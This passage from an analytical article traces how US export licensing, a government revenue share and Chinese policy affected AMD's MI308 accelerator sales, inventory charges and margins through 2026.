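The MI308 is such a chip, and the first direct figures for what the controls cost AMD relate to it. AMD's results do not give the date of the chip's first sale in China, but sales there had begun before April 2025, since Su told analysts that August that export restrictions had effectively eliminated them.

AMD has not explained how the MI308 relates to the MI309 in the Bloomberg story. The MI308 could be a slower version that AMD designed after officials objected, or a separate product that AMD was already developing. Judging by their names, both chips belong to the MI300 family, which is weak evidence for either explanation.

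In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to export the MI308 to China. AMD disclosed the requirement in a filing on April 16. It said it planned to apply for licenses but might not get them, and it expected charges of up to about $800 million for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. In May it estimated that it would also lose about $1.5 billion in revenue in 2025, including roughly $700 million in the second quarter.

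An inventory charge is the cost of chips and materials that a company has bought, or promised to buy, and no longer expects to sell. It reduces profit but not revenue. Lost sales are revenue the company would have received. AMD can calculate the charge from its own stock and contracts, but it has to estimate lost sales from orders and forecasts.

Adding them together to get $2.3 billion would count part of the loss twice. A company that makes a chip for $8 and then loses a $15 sale is $15 worse off than it expected to be, because it would have spent the $8 either way.

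AMD (2026) reports an operating loss of $134 million for the second quarter of 2025, after $800 million in inventory and related charges for the MI308. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $666 million. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, would have been about 54 percent instead of 43 percent.

The effect on revenue is harder to see. AMD's figures for the first half of 2025 imply that Data Center revenue fell by about $430 million, from about $3.67 billion in the first quarter to $3.24 billion in the second. That is less than the $700 million loss AMD had estimated for the MI308 alone. Growth in server processors may have hidden part of the loss, and AMD was also moving to its next accelerators, so the drop doesn't confirm or contradict the estimate.

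AMD's $1.5 billion was about 4 percent of its total 2025 revenue and equal to as much as 30 percent of its 2024 revenue from data center AI chips. Within three years of AMD reassuring investors, a restriction on selling one reduced-performance chip to China had become a serious matter for the Instinct business.

### Licenses and the government's share

In July 2025 AMD said the Commerce Department had told it that its license applications for the MI308 would move forward for review. The following month the Financial Times reported that AMD and Nvidia had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from MI308 and H20 sales in China in return for licenses, and President Trump confirmed the arrangement. BIS does not normally take a share of the sales it licenses.

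AMD (2025) reported no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter of 2025. On the results call that November, Su said AMD had received some licenses but was still working with customers on demand. AMD left the chip out of its forecast for the next quarter.

By the time of Su's remark about demand, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20, the closest rival to the MI308. AMD may therefore have lost some sales in late 2025 because of Chinese policy, or because buyers had turned to other suppliers during the months of uncertainty. AMD made its $1.5 billion estimate in May, before any of this was clear, and has not published a breakdown of the causes.

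AMD (2026) reported about $390 million in revenue from MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. It also released about $360 million in reserves for MI308 inventory and related charges, because it could now sell chips it had written off. That left a net charge of about $440 million for the year.

The $390 million is about a quarter of the revenue AMD had expected to lose. Su said on the February 2026 call that these sales were made under approved licenses and filled orders from early 2025, so some of the lost revenue was only delayed.

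AMD made little gross profit on the MI308 sales. It calculated that its adjusted gross profit for the quarter would have been $430 million lower without the inventory release and the MI308 revenue. Subtracting the release of about $360 million leaves roughly $70 million of gross profit on $390 million of sales, a margin of about 18 percent, compared with about 55 percent on the rest of AMD's revenue. The 18 percent is approximate because the inputs are rounded, but rounding alone could not produce so large a gap.

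A payment to the government could explain part of that gap. If AMD paid 15 percent of the $390 million, or just under $60 million, and recorded it as a cost of sales, the margin before the payment would have been about 33 percent. AMD did not mention a payment in its results announcement, so this is only a possibility. AMD may also have charged less for the MI308 than for its faster chips.

In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips entering the United States, and the White House gave the MI308 as an example. The tariff can apply to chips bound for China if they pass through the United States. That same month, BIS issued the rule that allowed case-by-case review for faster chips. Su said in February that AMD had applied for licenses to sell the MI325.

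### Sales in 2026

AMD forecast about $100 million in MI308 sales to China for the first quarter of 2026. Su said in February that AMD was not forecasting more because the situation was changing quickly.

| Quarter | MI308 sales to China | MI308 inventory charge or release |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | No figure given | $800 million charge |
| July to September 2025 | None | None given |
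| October to December 2025 | About $390 million | About $360 million released |
| January to March 2026 | About $100 million forecast, no result given | None given |
| April to June 2026 | No figure given | None given |

The table uses AMD's results announcements. The announcement for the first quarter of 2026 (AMD, 2026) has no MI308 figure. Su said on the earnings call that data center AI revenue fell modestly from the previous quarter because AMD had less revenue from China (transcript, AMD, 2026). Hu later said that China revenue in the quarter "is not material", according to MarketBeat. She must have meant revenue from accelerators, since AMD bills billions of dollars a year to China for its other products.

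Hu's remark helps a little in interpreting AMD's 2022 statement. If sales were close to the forecast, AMD was describing about $100 million, or about 1 percent of that quarter's $10.3 billion in revenue, as not material. One percent of revenue in an average quarter of 2022 would have been about $60 million. AMD may not always use "material" in the same way, so this figure gives only a sense of scale and is not an estimate of the MI250 sales it lost.

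In its second-quarter announcement, AMD mentioned the MI308 only to explain the charge it took a year earlier. It attributed the growth in data center revenue to its server processors and the MI350 series, a later generation of Instinct chips.

The MI308 now matters less to AMD's totals because the rest of the business has grown so fast. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reported data center revenue of $8.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026. In its best reported quarter, the MI308 brought in $390 million, about 7 percent of data center revenue at the time. The same amount would be less than 5 percent of the newer figure.

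None of these amounts can be applied to the MI309. In March 2024 AMD had a design that US officials reportedly objected to and a buyer nobody has named, while by 2025 it had a reduced chip, the MI308, in production, with customer orders and a large stock to write off. The MI308 orders make it more plausible that Chinese companies would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a slower MI300 chip in 2024, but AMD has never published an order, forecast or charge for the MI309.
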